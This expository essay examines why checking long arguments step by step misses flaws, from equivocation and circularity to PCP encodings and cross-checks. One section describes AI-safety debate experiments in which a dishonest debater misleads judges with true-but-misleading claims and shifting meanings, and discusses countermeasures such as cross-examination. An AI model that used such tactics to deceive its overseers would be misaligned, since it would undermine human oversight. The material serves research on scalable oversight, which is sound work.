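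Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the argument. In a 2009 experiment by Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, mathematicians rated a merely probable argument more than 17 points higher on average when they knew it came from a textbook by the famous mathematician J. E. Littlewood. The experiment found no such effect for deductive proofs, though perhaps only because the proofs were simple.

The validity of steps like these is a matter of degree. The natural measure is the probability that the step's claim is true, given the earlier claims and everything else the reader knows. The required probability depends on the purpose. A civil court may accept an inference that makes a claim more likely than not, while a criminal court requires much more before it convicts. Many scientists accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time, but particle physicists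 announce a discovery only when that figure is below about one in 3.5 million. Like the graders' rubric, these thresholds turn a degree of support into a yes or a no.

### Sampling steps that have degrees of support

Suppose an argument has 50 steps, its conclusion depends on every step being true, and each step has a 98% chance of being true if all the earlier ones are. The chance that all 50 are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Most readers would accept any one of these steps. A reader who simply accepts or rejects each step could therefore accept all 50 and believe a conclusion that is probably false, unless something else supports it.

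Random sampling can work quite well when the weakness is spread evenly across the steps, because any ten steps will show it, provided the reader estimates probabilities instead of giving yes-or-no verdicts. A reader who rates all ten at 98% and assumes that the others are similar will arrive at 36% for the whole argument without reading the others. But the ratings have to be very precise, since rating each step at 99.5% would give 78%. Few people can reliably tell a 98% inference from a 99.5% one, and mathematicians' ratings of the same argument about a sequence differed by as much as 100 points.

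A single weak step is still hard to find by random sampling. If an argument has 50 steps, of which 49 each have a 99.9% chance of holding and one has a 30% chance, the whole argument has a 29% chance of holding. A random sample of ten steps misses the weak one 80% of the time, and a reader who misses it will estimate the argument's chance at 95%.

Differences in standards can change the result even more. Suppose a strict reader would object to 300 of an argument's 1,000 steps because they leave too much out, and a lenient reader would object to only one. If each checks a random sample of 20 steps, the strict reader will object to at least one 99.9% of the time, and the lenient reader 2% of the time. The argument is the same in both cases, so whether it passes a spot-check depends mainly on how strict the reader is.

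Disagreement also limits the value of a second opinion. If one reader has overlooked an error, another can point it out, and the first will usually concede. But most of the mathematicians who accepted the calculus argument did not change their verdict when they heard the objection. In such cases, a second reader provides another opinion but may not bring the two closer to agreement.

People who commission a check can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a standard beforehand, as the designers of AI graders do.

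## Flaws that no single step contains

Readers who agree on a standard and check every step against it can still approve an argument that fails. The proof that 1 = 2 has an error in one line, which a critic can point to. Other arguments fail because of how their steps fit together or because of something no step mentions.

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for long mathematical proofs that was designed with this problem in mind. The system divides a proof into sections, and a reviewer checks each one against its assigned task and the earlier sections it relies on. A separate verifier then reads the whole finished proof, because sections that each look plausible may still not form a valid proof. For example, a definition may change between sections, a case may be missing, or the conclusion may not match the original question.

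### A word that changes meaning

An argument equivocates if it relies on a word having one meaning in one place and another meaning elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example: the end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. The trick is obvious when the sentences stand side by side, but less so when they are far apart. Suppose a long report on a new drug contains these steps:

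1. Nobody died in the trial, so the drug is safe. (page 5)
2. Doctors needn't monitor patients who take a safe drug. (page 60)
3. So doctors needn't monitor patients who take this drug. (page 61)

The first step is sound if "safe" means that the drug killed nobody in the trial, and the second is sound if it means that the drug does no serious harm. If the drug damages the liver without killing anyone, no single meaning makes both steps sound. But people who check one step at a time will tend to read "safe" in whichever sense makes that step sound, as charitable readers usually do.

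### Small tolerances that add up

One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't, and if two don't, then three don't. After 999,999 such steps, it follows that a million grains don't make a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Every step looks right, because a single grain surely can't turn something that isn't a heap into one.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains. Some think that "heap" has a sharp boundary, so one of the steps is false, but nobody can know which. Supervaluationists hold that some step is false although no particular step is, because every acceptable way of making the word precise makes some step false, but not always the same one. Others think that truth comes in degrees, and that many of the steps are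 very slightly less than fully true. Whichever view is right, a reader who checks the steps one at a time won't find one to reject.

Approximations can add up in the same way. Suppose an engineer estimates the cost of a bridge at $10 million, and 70 people revise the figure in turn. Each raises it by 1% and rightly says that this is well within the uncertainty of the estimate they received. The final figure is 1.01⁷⁰ times the first, or just over $20 million. If each person had been as likely to lower the figure as to raise it, most of the changes would have cancelled out, leaving a total change of typically about 8%. Small changes do the most damage when something, such as a wish to be cautious, pushes them all in the same direction.

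### Claims that are each probably true

In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of any given ticket that it will lose. But together, these million beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, recounts that the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who devised this paradox, concluded that reasonable beliefs don't always combine into a reasonable belief.

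Makinson had published a related puzzle, the preface paradox, in 1965. A textbook writer believes every statement in the book, but admits in the preface that some errors must remain. Suppose the book makes 300 statements, each with a 99.5% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is about 22%. The writer is right to believe each statement and right to doubt that the whole book is correct. Someone who checks a long argument may be in the same position, and can reasonably report, "I found nothing wrong with any step, but there is probably a mistake somewhere."

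Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 99.5%, and checking one statement at a time doesn't show where in that range it lies.

### Support that runs in a circle

Suppose chapter 2 of a history book dates a manuscript to about 1400 because its handwriting matches that of a charter from about 1400. Chapter 9 dates the charter to about 1400 because its handwriting matches that of the manuscript. Each inference is reasonable if its premise is true. But the book offers no other evidence for either date, so both documents could equally well date from 1450.

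The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats begging the question as a fault in how an argument justifies belief, not as a fault of logic. The conclusion follows from the premises, but a reader who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premises. Every step in a circular argument will therefore pass a check of local validity.

### A missing consideration

Suppose a doctor writes that 90 of the 100 patients who took a new headache pill felt better within a day, that none had side effects, and that the pill is cheap. The doctor concludes that people with headaches should take it. All three statements are true. But the doctor doesn't mention that 90 of another 100 patients, who took a sugar pill, also felt better within a day.

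The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists suppressed evidence among the fallacies, though the doctor may not know about the sugar pills. Whether or not the omission is deliberate, someone could confirm every statement and still be misled. Makinson shows that unless the stated evidence makes a conclusion certain, a further fact can reduce its probability to zero.

### A sound argument for a different claim

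An argument can also be sound throughout but prove something slightly different from what was asked. For example, a proof that Calgary isn't the biggest city in Canada doesn't refute the claim that it is the fastest growing.

This happened with a problem about factorials that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that the AI system Aristotle had found a proof. But the problem's wording was vague, and nobody was sure that Erdős had meant the version the proof settled. Participants in an online forum then identified the version they took to be the real problem. The next day Barreto asked another AI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, whether it could extend the argument to that version, and the problem now counts as solved.

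The difference can matter even when both versions are precise. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) notes that an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations applies only to the version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Anyone who wanted to know about fluids without such a force could check every line of the proof and still not have an answer. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns that a computer-checked proof of a weakened formal statement does not settle the intended conjecture.

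### Misleading implications and ambiguity in debates

Two of these problems arose when researchers at OpenAI tested whether people could judge answers to questions they didn't fully understand by following a debate between experts. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about tricky physics puzzles in which one debater argued honestly for the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

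In the structured version of these debates, each debater supported their answer with a few short claims. Each later round dealt with just one point of disagreement from the round before, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest point. This is similar to a spot-check, except that the step examined isn't chosen at random.

In the debates described in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but pointed to the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of misleading implications. The honest debater had to choose one claim to contest, but all of them were true. To fix this, the researchers added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything the debaters had said in it. The honest debater could then contest the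 argument as a whole and explain why the true claims didn't support the conclusion.

The other problem was ambiguity. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the extra ice under water takes the place of the lost air, and nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would raise the water level, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use the first meaning to defend the increase and the second to defend the spill.

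An honest debater could try to explain the ambiguity, but this didn't work reliably within the tight length limits. Judges couldn't simply penalise vague language either, because the limits forced honest debaters to be vague too.

Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced cross-examination, in which an AI debater can question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference that the water spills over. If it says the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the inconsistency.

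The same method could help when a computation's intermediate states are too large for a judge to read. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a false final result and describes the halfway state only vaguely. At least one half of the computation must contain an error, but the debater can interpret the halfway state one way when defending the first half and another way when defending the second. The opponent can prevent this by asking a copy of the debater for a particular bit of the halfway state before deciding which half to attack.

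Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. In one, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the question. In another, the debaters went back and replayed the debate if an answer was a surprise, which required both to act in good faith. They thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples, but didn't report how much it improved judges' accuracy. They also suspected that a sufficiently evasive debater might defeat it. Neither remedy solved the separate problem of obfuscated arguments, in which even the honest debater can't find the flaw.

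### Writing out the hidden premises

A critic might reply that these flaws seem to have no location only because the arguments leave some premises unstated, and that if the author wrote them all out, each flaw would turn up in a particular step. This reply works for some of the examples above, and some methods of checking arguments rely on it.

Replacing a word with its definition can expose a change in its meaning. If the drug report replaced "safe" with "caused no deaths in the trial" throughout, the claim on page 60 would become that doctors needn't monitor patients who take a drug that caused no deaths in its trial. A reader could reject that step without reading the rest of the report. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) likewise tells an AI checker to check that an established result uses the same definitions as the claim it supports.

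Circular support also shows up in a single step if authors number their claims and let each claim rest only on earlier ones. Every circle must then contain at least one step that breaks the rule, and a computer can find that step without understanding the subject. Lin and colleagues' system records which sections of a proof depend on which others, and forbids loops. Such a rule can still miss a circle if the author rewords the conclusion and presents it as an independent premise, so someone has to notice that the two sentences make the same claim.

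An argument that proves the wrong statement relies on a hidden premise that its conclusion answers the original question. A reader can test this premise by comparing the conclusion with the question, however long the argument is. The test depends on how well the question is stated, as Erdős's problem shows. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano let debaters consult a "question-definer", who explained what the puzzle meant but didn't see the debate. This kept the meaning of the question from shifting to suit either side.

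Arguments that rely on small tolerances or merely probable claims must state their error bounds as well as their hidden premises. If all 70 people who revised the cost of the bridge had also recorded the total change since the first estimate, the last would have had to write that the cost had doubled. The sorites argument is harder to repair, because nobody agrees on how much one grain matters. An author could define a heap as at least 1,000 grains, which would make the step from 999 to 1,000 false, but the argument would then no longer be about heaps in the ordinary sense.

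For probable claims, Makinson recommends a bound that goes back to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole. The chance that at least one of several claims is false is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being false. For 300 statements, each with a 0.5% chance of being false, the sum is 150%, so the bound guarantees nothing. It guarantees a 90% chance that all 300 are true only if each is about 99.97% certain. Makinson compares combining probable claims to compressing a digital image. Each compression loses a little detail, so it is best to start with a sharp image and not compress it too often.

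Conditional probabilities can sometimes give a more precise answer. Barnes and Christiano asked debaters to judge each claim on the assumption that the earlier answers were correct. This exposes the problem in the lottery, because if the first 999,999 tickets lose, the last one must win. It doesn't expose a weak statement in the textbook. If the errors are independent, each statement still has a 99.5% chance of being true, and the problem appears only when all 300 probabilities are multiplied together.

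Omission is the exception. The doctor could write out the hidden premise that no other fact about the pill matters. The flaw would then have a location, because that premise is false. But readers can't judge it from the page alone, just as they can't judge other default steps, and the missing facts could be anywhere. An honest doctor would assume the same about a pill that works, so stating the premise doesn't help readers tell the two cases apart.

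Some omissions in mathematics are easier to find because the problem determines what the proof must cover. If a proof about all whole numbers deals with the positive and negative ones but not zero, a checker can see that zero is missing. Nie and colleagues tell their AI checkers to treat a missing case as a serious error. A medical recommendation comes with no list of the facts that might bear on it, so omissions there are harder to find.

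Most missing facts do little harm. Makinson describes a result by Johnson and Parikh for a simple model in which all possibilities are equally likely. In that model, if the evidence makes a claim 95% probable, for example, almost any fact chosen at random would leave it at least 94% probable. But authors don't leave out facts at random. A dishonest author leaves out the most damaging facts, and an honest one who is already convinced may never look for them.

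## Why error-spreading encodings do not apply to human judgement

A random check can easily miss a lone error, even one that a computer would recognise at once. Sudan's example in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* is a list of conditions that nobody can satisfy completely, although some choice of values satisfies all but one. Such lists are easy to write. This one has 999 yes-or-no variables and 1,000 conditions:

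- x₁ is true.
- If x₁ is true, then x₂ is true. If x₂ is true, then x₃ is true. The conditions continue in this way up to x₉₉₉.
- x₉₉₉ is false.

The first 999 conditions make every variable true, which contradicts the last one. An author who falsely claims to have satisfied every condition must violate at least one, but can choose which. Making the first 400 variables true and the rest false, for example, violates only the condition linking x₄₀₀ to x₄₀₁. A checker who tests one condition at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the violation.

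The PCP theorem lets the checker demand a different format, in which reading a few random parts is very likely to expose a violated condition. The best-known way to build such a format turns both the values and the conditions into polynomials, but nobody knows how to do this with a person's judgement.

### How one difference spreads

An error-spreading encoding rewrites data so that changing one part of the original changes most of the encoded version. Many such encodings rely on a fact about polynomials, expressions such as 6x² + 6x + 1. Just as exactly one straight line passes through two given points, exactly one polynomial with no power above x² takes three given values at three given points, and the pattern continues for longer lists. An author can therefore encode a list of numbers by finding the polynomial that takes those values at the first few points, then writing out its values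 at many more.

A small example uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and replaces every result with its remainder after division by 11, so 7 + 8 = 4. If the entries of a list are a polynomial's values at points 0, 1 and 2, the list 1, 2, 3 gives x + 1, and the list 1, 2, 4 gives 6x² + 6x + 1. These are their values at all 11 points.

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
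| List 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| List 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The original lists differ in one entry out of three, but the encoded versions differ in nine out of 11.

The effect is stronger for longer lists and larger number systems. Suppose two lists of 1,000 numbers differ in a single entry, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 1,000,003, the smallest seven-digit prime according to OEIS's *Smallest n-digit prime*. Because this number is prime, the remainders form a field, meaning that one can divide by any of them except zero. Each list becomes a polynomial with no power above x⁹⁹⁹, and two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 999 points. These two already agree at the 999 points where the lists match, so they must differ at the other 999,004. Checking one random point therefore reveals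 the difference with a probability above 99.9%, compared with 0.1% for checking one random entry of the original lists.

Two companies could use this method to check that their copies of a contract are identical. Each encodes its copy, and they compare the results at a random point. They will almost certainly notice if one copy lacks a comma, but not if both copies have the same comma in the wrong place. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. Comparing faithful copies of the same text could not have revealed that mistake.

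### Turning the rules of a proof into polynomials

Someone who checks a proof has no correct copy to compare it with, so a PCP must also test whether the encoded object obeys the rules of proof. To make this test possible, its designers write the rules as polynomials.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The condition "if x is true, then y is true" fails only when x is 1 and y is 0, so it holds exactly when x(1 − y) = 0. Now suppose the author of the false claim about the 1,000 conditions encodes the 999 values as a polynomial A, so that A(1) is the value of x₁, A(2) is the value of x₂, and so on. The conditions become

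- A(1) = 1
- A(k)(1 − A(k + 1)) = 0 for every k from 1 to 998
- A(999) = 0

The checker can test the 998 conditions in the middle all at once by asking the author for a further polynomial, Q, such that

A(x)(1 − A(x + 1)) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 998) Q(x)

Such a Q exists exactly when the left side is zero at every point from 1 to 998, because a polynomial is zero at a point c exactly when x − c divides it. The checker picks a random point r out of the 1,000,003, looks up A(r), A(r + 1) and Q(r), and tests whether the two sides match. If the author has violated any condition, the two sides are different polynomials with no power above x¹⁹⁹⁶, so they match at no more than 1,996 points. The checker therefore reads these three numbers, along with A(1) and A(999), and catches the author with a probability above 99.8%.

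A dishonest author could also hand in tables of numbers that don't come from polynomials. A full PCP includes a test for this, and it adds further encoding so that the checker reads a few bits instead of a few large numbers. Behera, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) describe their proof of the PCP theorem as the simplest known algebraic one. Like this example, it uses interpolation and multiplication of polynomials, among other things.

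The length of PCPs used to be a serious drawback. Sudan optimistically estimated that one early construction would lengthen a proof from n to about n^1,000,000. Later constructions produce PCPs only moderately longer than the original proof, so length is no longer prohibitive in theory for formal proofs.

### What informal arguments lack

The method needs four things, and informal arguments fall short on each.

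| What the method needs | In the example | In an informal argument |
|---|---|---|
| A finite alphabet | The values 0 and 1 | Prose has an alphabet, but encoding the letters protects the wording, while the meaning also depends on what readers know |
| A fixed statement | The list of 1,000 conditions | The conclusion may be vague, or a word such as "safe" may change its meaning along the way |
| A mechanical rule | Insert the values and see whether the condition holds | Competent readers may disagree about whether a step is valid |
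| The rule as a formula | x(1 − y) = 0 | A person can give a verdict on a step, but nobody can write that person's judgement as a formula |

People can overcome some of these problems by agreement. Suppose both sides in a dispute over sick pay settle on an exact wording and let one physician, who always gives the same answer to the same question, decide whether each step is valid. Each step then has a definite verdict, which anyone can learn by asking. But the physician's judgement is a black box, or oracle, and there is still no formula for it.

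The encoded test needs a formula because the checker applies it at random points far outside the original list. At point 712,304, the polynomial A might have the value 518,227. This number is a mixture of all 999 original values and is neither true nor false, but the checker can still put it into x(1 − y) and get an answer. The physician can judge any of the argument's actual steps, but can't judge a numerical mixture of all of them. If the physician gave a verdict anyway, nothing would make it consistent with the verdicts on the actual steps.

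Not every proof of the PCP theorem depends on this trick. Sudan describes one by Irit Dinur that starts with a map-colouring problem in which a colouring might violate only one condition. Dinur repeatedly transforms the problem, doubling the share of violated conditions each time until it reaches a fixed level. Each round enlarges the problem by only a constant factor, and about ten rounds are enough if the share starts at one in 1,000. But this method also needs every condition written out as a list of the colour pairs allowed for neighbouring points, and a black box doesn't provide such a list for the steps it judges.

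### Black boxes that defeat every encoding

The failure of two methods doesn't rule out a third, so the stronger evidence comes from theorems that cover every possible encoding. Fortnow proved in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) that the PCP theorem is false when the original proof and the checker may both consult certain black boxes. Complexity theorists say a theorem relativises if it stays true whenever all parties may consult the same black box, so the PCP theorem does not relativise.

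Fortnow's proof uses claims of the form "the black box answers yes to at least one question of this length". An honest author can prove such a claim by writing down the question, and a checker who reads all of it can then put it to the black box. But suppose the question is 100 bits long and the checker reads only ten bits of the proof. For any given coin tosses, those ten bits allow the checker to behave in at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways. If the checker asks the black box up to 1,000 questions each time, it can ask only about a million different questions across all possible proofs. There are about 10³⁰ questions of that length, so for almost any choice of the right question, the checker will hardly ever ask it, however the author encodes the proof.

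The checker therefore behaves almost the same way whether the black box answers yes to that one question or no to all of them, so it must either reject a true claim or accept a false one. In the general theorem, the checker may read nᵏ bits of the proof, for any fixed k, but the question has n²ᵏ bits. Even many more coin tosses than the PCP theorem allows don't help.

Suppose one judge approves every step of a conjunctive argument of 1,000 steps, while a second judge rejects one step, chosen at random, and approves the rest. Under the first judge, an honest author can produce an encoded proof that the checker must accept, and a dishonest author can submit the same text under the second judge. The checker can tell the two cases apart only by asking about the step on which the judges disagree.

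A checker who asks about 20 of the 1,000 steps will notice the difference 2% of the time, as in an ordinary spot-check. To match the PCP theorem's guarantee of catching a false claim at least half the time, the checker would have to ask about 500 steps. Better encoding can't reduce this number, because the author submits the same text in both cases.

Fortnow built a black box specifically to defeat PCPs, but Chiesa and Liu (2020) showed in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* that black boxes whose answers come from coin tosses defeat them too. In their problem, an author must produce a text of t bits such that the black box gives a favourable answer to each of t questions about it. This closely resembles a conjunctive argument whose every step a judge must approve. They proved that no PCP can reduce the amount a checker reads by more than a constant factor,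 even if the checker may spend far more time than it would take to read the full text. For some computations in which no author supplies a text, PCPs can't reduce the checker's time by more than a constant factor either.

A PCP has to withstand any text, including one that would take a billion years to find. Cryptographers often settle for succinct proofs, which are short and quick to check but only have to be too hard for a cheat with limited resources to fake. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that even this weaker guarantee is out of reach for computations that consult a random black box, even if the checker can question the author over many rounds. In part of the proof, the cheat follows the honest author's procedure but pretends that the black box gave the opposite answer to one crucial question. This takes hardly any more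 work than being honest, so limiting the cheat's resources doesn't help.

### Black boxes that can answer for mixtures

Some black boxes do have the structure that encodings need. Suppose a black box gives answers for ordinary questions and also for the numerical mixtures at all the other points, and these answers fit a single polynomial. The checker can then use them much as it would use the formula x(1 − y).

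Under a related theorem, IP = PSPACE, a checker who questions a far more powerful prover can verify any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even one that would take too long for the checker to repeat. The theorem fails for some black boxes, but Fortnow showed that it holds for those with a suitable extension to mixtures. He left open whether the same was true of PCPs.

Even the right algebraic structure restores only part of what the PCP theorem offers. Chiesa and Liu found that PCPs still don't meaningfully reduce the work of checking some computations that consult a random polynomial of low degree, meaning one with only low powers. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner showed that succinct proofs do exist for computations that consult such a polynomial. But Barbara and colleagues point out that this construction relies on a cryptographic assumption, so it protects only against cheats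 with limited computing power.

Human judges don't have this structure. A physician may well give consistent opinions on similar patients, but the structure requires much more. The physician would need an opinion on every numerical mixture of patients, and all of those opinions would have to fit one polynomial.

### A rule of thumb for human judges

Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect these theorems to the problem of supervising AI systems. They consider models that write laws or contracts, where human judgement decides what counts as correct. They treat this judgement as a black box and point out that the PCP theorem and IP = PSPACE do not hold when computations can consult a black box. Their method avoids this problem by having two AI systems argue against each other.

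Researchers in AI safety have drawn from this a more general rule of thumb that a theorem about checking proofs is relevant to human judges only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when everyone can consult the same black box. If it fails in that setting, its proof probably depends on looking inside the box, which nobody can do with a person. The rule is useful because it quickly excludes some of the most impressive results on proof checking, including the PCP theorem.

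Those who propose the rule call it only a heuristic, partly because they haven't defined exactly what counts as a result that fails to relativise. They would welcome an exception, since techniques that fail to relativise are often more powerful. The rule covers cases where people do the checking, and other techniques may work with a more precise checker. A method can also pass the test and still fail. A single shared black box can represent human intuition and its limits, but an AI system may have intuitions of its own that its human judges can't consult.

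Results about black boxes don't always hold without one, as Fortnow's own work shows. In 1986 Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed a black box for which certain claims have no interactive proof, and they conjectured that such claims exist without a black box too. In 1989 Fortnow and three colleagues proved that conjecture wrong. The proof that IP = PSPACE soon followed, and Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that this equality fails for almost all black boxes, even though it is true without one. So a method that fails with a black box can't treat the judge as one, but it might still work if someone could write out the judge's rules in full.

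Such results also depend on how the checker may query the black box. Other researchers had argued that even verifying a proof by checking all its small parts fails to relativise. Fortnow objected that they had let the checker send the black box only queries shorter than the checker's own input. He let the checker point to a passage of the proof and run the black box on it, and checking every part then worked for all black boxes.

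This way of asking is natural with human judges, since one can hand an expert a page and ask whether its reasoning is right. It would also avoid the problem in the example with the 100-bit question, because the checker could point to the question without reading it. But it doesn't help with the two judges who disagree about one step, because that argument counts only how many steps the checker asks about, and pointing to a step counts as asking. An expert can therefore check a long argument by judging every step, but can't use an encoding to skip most of them.

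### Are people really like arbitrary black boxes?

Human judgement is much more predictable than a series of coin tosses. A mathematician who accepts one correct use of factoring will accept the next, and an experienced colleague can often guess what a referee will object to. Chiesa and Liu suggest that if a checker could learn how a black box behaves from a few questions, it might replace the box with a program that imitates it and then use ordinary PCP techniques.

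This is a good reply for routine steps. Everyone can agree on the rule against dividing by zero, and a computer can apply it. Translating an argument into a formal language lets a computer check many more steps in the same way.

A program that imitates an expert's judgement is less reliable on the steps where that judgement is most needed. If it predicts the expert's verdicts correctly 99.9% of the time, it will get about one verdict wrong in an argument of 1,000 typical steps. A dishonest author can do more damage by finding a step that the program accepts but the expert would reject, and building an argument around it. A PCP will then correctly confirm that the program accepts every step, even though the argument is wrong. It can also be unclear whose verdicts the program should imitate, as when mathematicians split 27% to 73% over a short calculus argument.

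Two of Chiesa and Liu's results suggest that partial knowledge of a judge doesn't remove the obstacle. It remains even if everyone knows the black box's answers to any finite set of questions, or if the answers depart slightly from randomness. But these theorems describe what happens as questions and computations grow without limit, and a person can answer only a limited number of questions in a lifetime. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about any particular human judge.

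Nobody has found a general way to tell which black boxes allow useful PCPs. Chiesa and Liu call such a test the "holy grail" of this line of research. The theorems rule out an encoding that works for every possible judge, but they leave open whether human judgement has some regularity that an encoding could use. Someone would have to find that regularity, and it would have to hold for the unusual steps where an author is most likely to make a mistake or hide one.

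### Encoding an AI judge

Another objection is that the judge need not be a person. An AI model is a computer program, so someone with access to its code and parameters can write out its computation as arithmetic. If a model judges the steps of an argument, an author could in principle encode the model's whole computation as a PCP.

This is correct, but producing the encoding would take a lot of computation. Chiesa and Liu explain that when a computation uses the same function n times, the work of producing a PCP typically grows with n times the size of the function written out as arithmetic. Cryptographers therefore design functions that take few operations to write out. Language models are much larger. If a model has 100 billion parameters and uses each in one multiplication and one addition for every word it reads, then judging 1,000 passages of 500 words takes about 10¹⁷ operations, all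 of which the author would have to encode.

More efficient methods might solve that problem, but the PCP would still prove only that a particular model, given a particular text, returned the verdict "valid", not that the verdict was right. The encoding spreads any error in running the model, so that a few random readings expose it. If the model runs correctly but misses a mistake in the argument, the encoding does not spread that mistake. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues tested missed 40% of the errors planted in papers, and it would have missed just as many if it had supplied a valid PCP with each report.

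The same limit applies to human judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement "is fallible in many ways" and leave open how well their method would work with a judge who gets some questions wrong. A signed statement from a physician proves that the physician gave an opinion, but the opinion may still be mistaken.

A proof that a model produced a particular output could still be useful. A journal might require authors to run a certain checking model, and a PCP would let the editors confirm that an author had done so without running the model themselves. But if the model's output was that Kempe's two colour swaps can safely be made one after the other, the PCP would confirm only that the model produced this output, not that it is correct.

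## Cross-checks and redundancy in ordinary reasoning

Nobody knows how to encode an argument so that an error in a person's judgement shows up throughout the encoding, but people can cross-check a conclusion by testing it without using the steps offered for it. For example, a shopkeeper can check the day's sales records by counting the cash in the till instead of rereading them.

### Chains and cables

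In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Charles Sanders Peirce urged philosophers to imitate the successful sciences and trust the number and variety of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. He wrote that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but the fibres of a cable may be "ever so slender" if there are enough of them and they are closely connected. Haack (2020), in *From the Chain to the Cable*, explains that Peirce was criticising René Descartes, who had modelled philosophy on mathematical proof and relied on a single thread of inference.

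Peirce described a chain of reasoning as no stronger than its weakest link. Wimsatt (1981) points out in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that an argument that could fail at any step is even weaker than its weakest step, because the chances of error at the separate steps compound. Separate derivations of the same conclusion make it more reliable. If three independent derivations each have a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is about 94%.

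Wimsatt calls a result robust if several methods that are at least partly independent all lead to it. He took the word from the biologist Richard Levins, who studied animal populations with several mathematical models, each of which simplified nature in a different way. Levins trusted the results that the models agreed on.

Reducing a theory to a few axioms can make it fragile, because it makes the derivations longer and removes alternative routes to each result. The physicist Richard Feynman thought physicists were better off remembering many connected facts, so that they could rebuild any they forgot from the rest.

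### Checking a formula without its derivation

Suppose a bucket has a circular top of radius R, a circular bottom of radius r, and depth h. Its volume is

V = πh(R² + Rr + r²)/3

A student has derived this formula in three pages of calculus, and a reader wants to check it without reading the derivation. The reader can use four quick checks, each of which exposes a different mistake.

| Check | A wrong formula that fails | A wrong formula that passes |
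|---|---|---|
| Units: multiplying three lengths gives a volume | πh²(R² + Rr + r²)/3 | πh(R² + Rr + r²)/2 |
| Special case: if r = R, the bucket is a cylinder of volume πR²h | πh(R² + Rr + r²)/2 | πh(R² + r²)/2 |
| Limiting case: as r shrinks to zero, the bucket becomes a cone of volume πR²h/3 | πh(R² + r²)/2 | πh(R² + 2r²)/3 |
| Symmetry: turning the bucket over swaps R and r but leaves the volume unchanged | πh(R² + 2r²)/3 | πh(R² + r²)/2 |

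Together the checks are much stronger than any one of them. Suppose the reader knows that the answer has the form πh(aR² + bRr + cr²). The cone gives a = 1/3, symmetry gives c = a, and the cylinder gives a + b + c = 1, so only the correct formula meets all three conditions.

The reader could also derive the volume by treating the bucket as a cone with its tip cut off and subtracting the tip's volume from that of the whole cone. This would expose a slip in the calculus, but not the mistake of assuming that the bucket's curved sides are straight.

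Finally, the reader could test the formula by filling a real bucket. If R is 15 centimetres, r is 10 and h is 30, the formula gives 14.9 litres, while πh(R² + r²)/2 gives 15.3. A measuring jug accurate to a tenth of a litre would show which is right, but one accurate only to half a litre would not.

Bookkeepers build a cross-check into their records by entering every transaction twice. When a shop pays $540 for stock, the bookkeeper enters $540 on the debit side of the stock account and $540 on the credit side of the cash account. Total debits must equal total credits, so writing $450 on one side by mistake makes the totals differ by $90. The totals still match if the bookkeeper forgets the transaction altogether, enters the same wrong amount on both sides, or chooses the wrong account.

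### Casting out nines

Casting out nines is an old check on arithmetic. To check that 347 × 268 = 92,996, a reader can proceed as follows.

1. Add up the digits of each number being multiplied, and repeat until one digit is left. For 347 this gives 14 and then 5. For 268 it gives 16 and then 7.
2. Multiply the two results and reduce the product in the same way: 5 × 7 = 35, which gives 8.
3. Reduce the answer in the same way: 9 + 2 + 9 + 9 + 6 = 35, which also gives 8.

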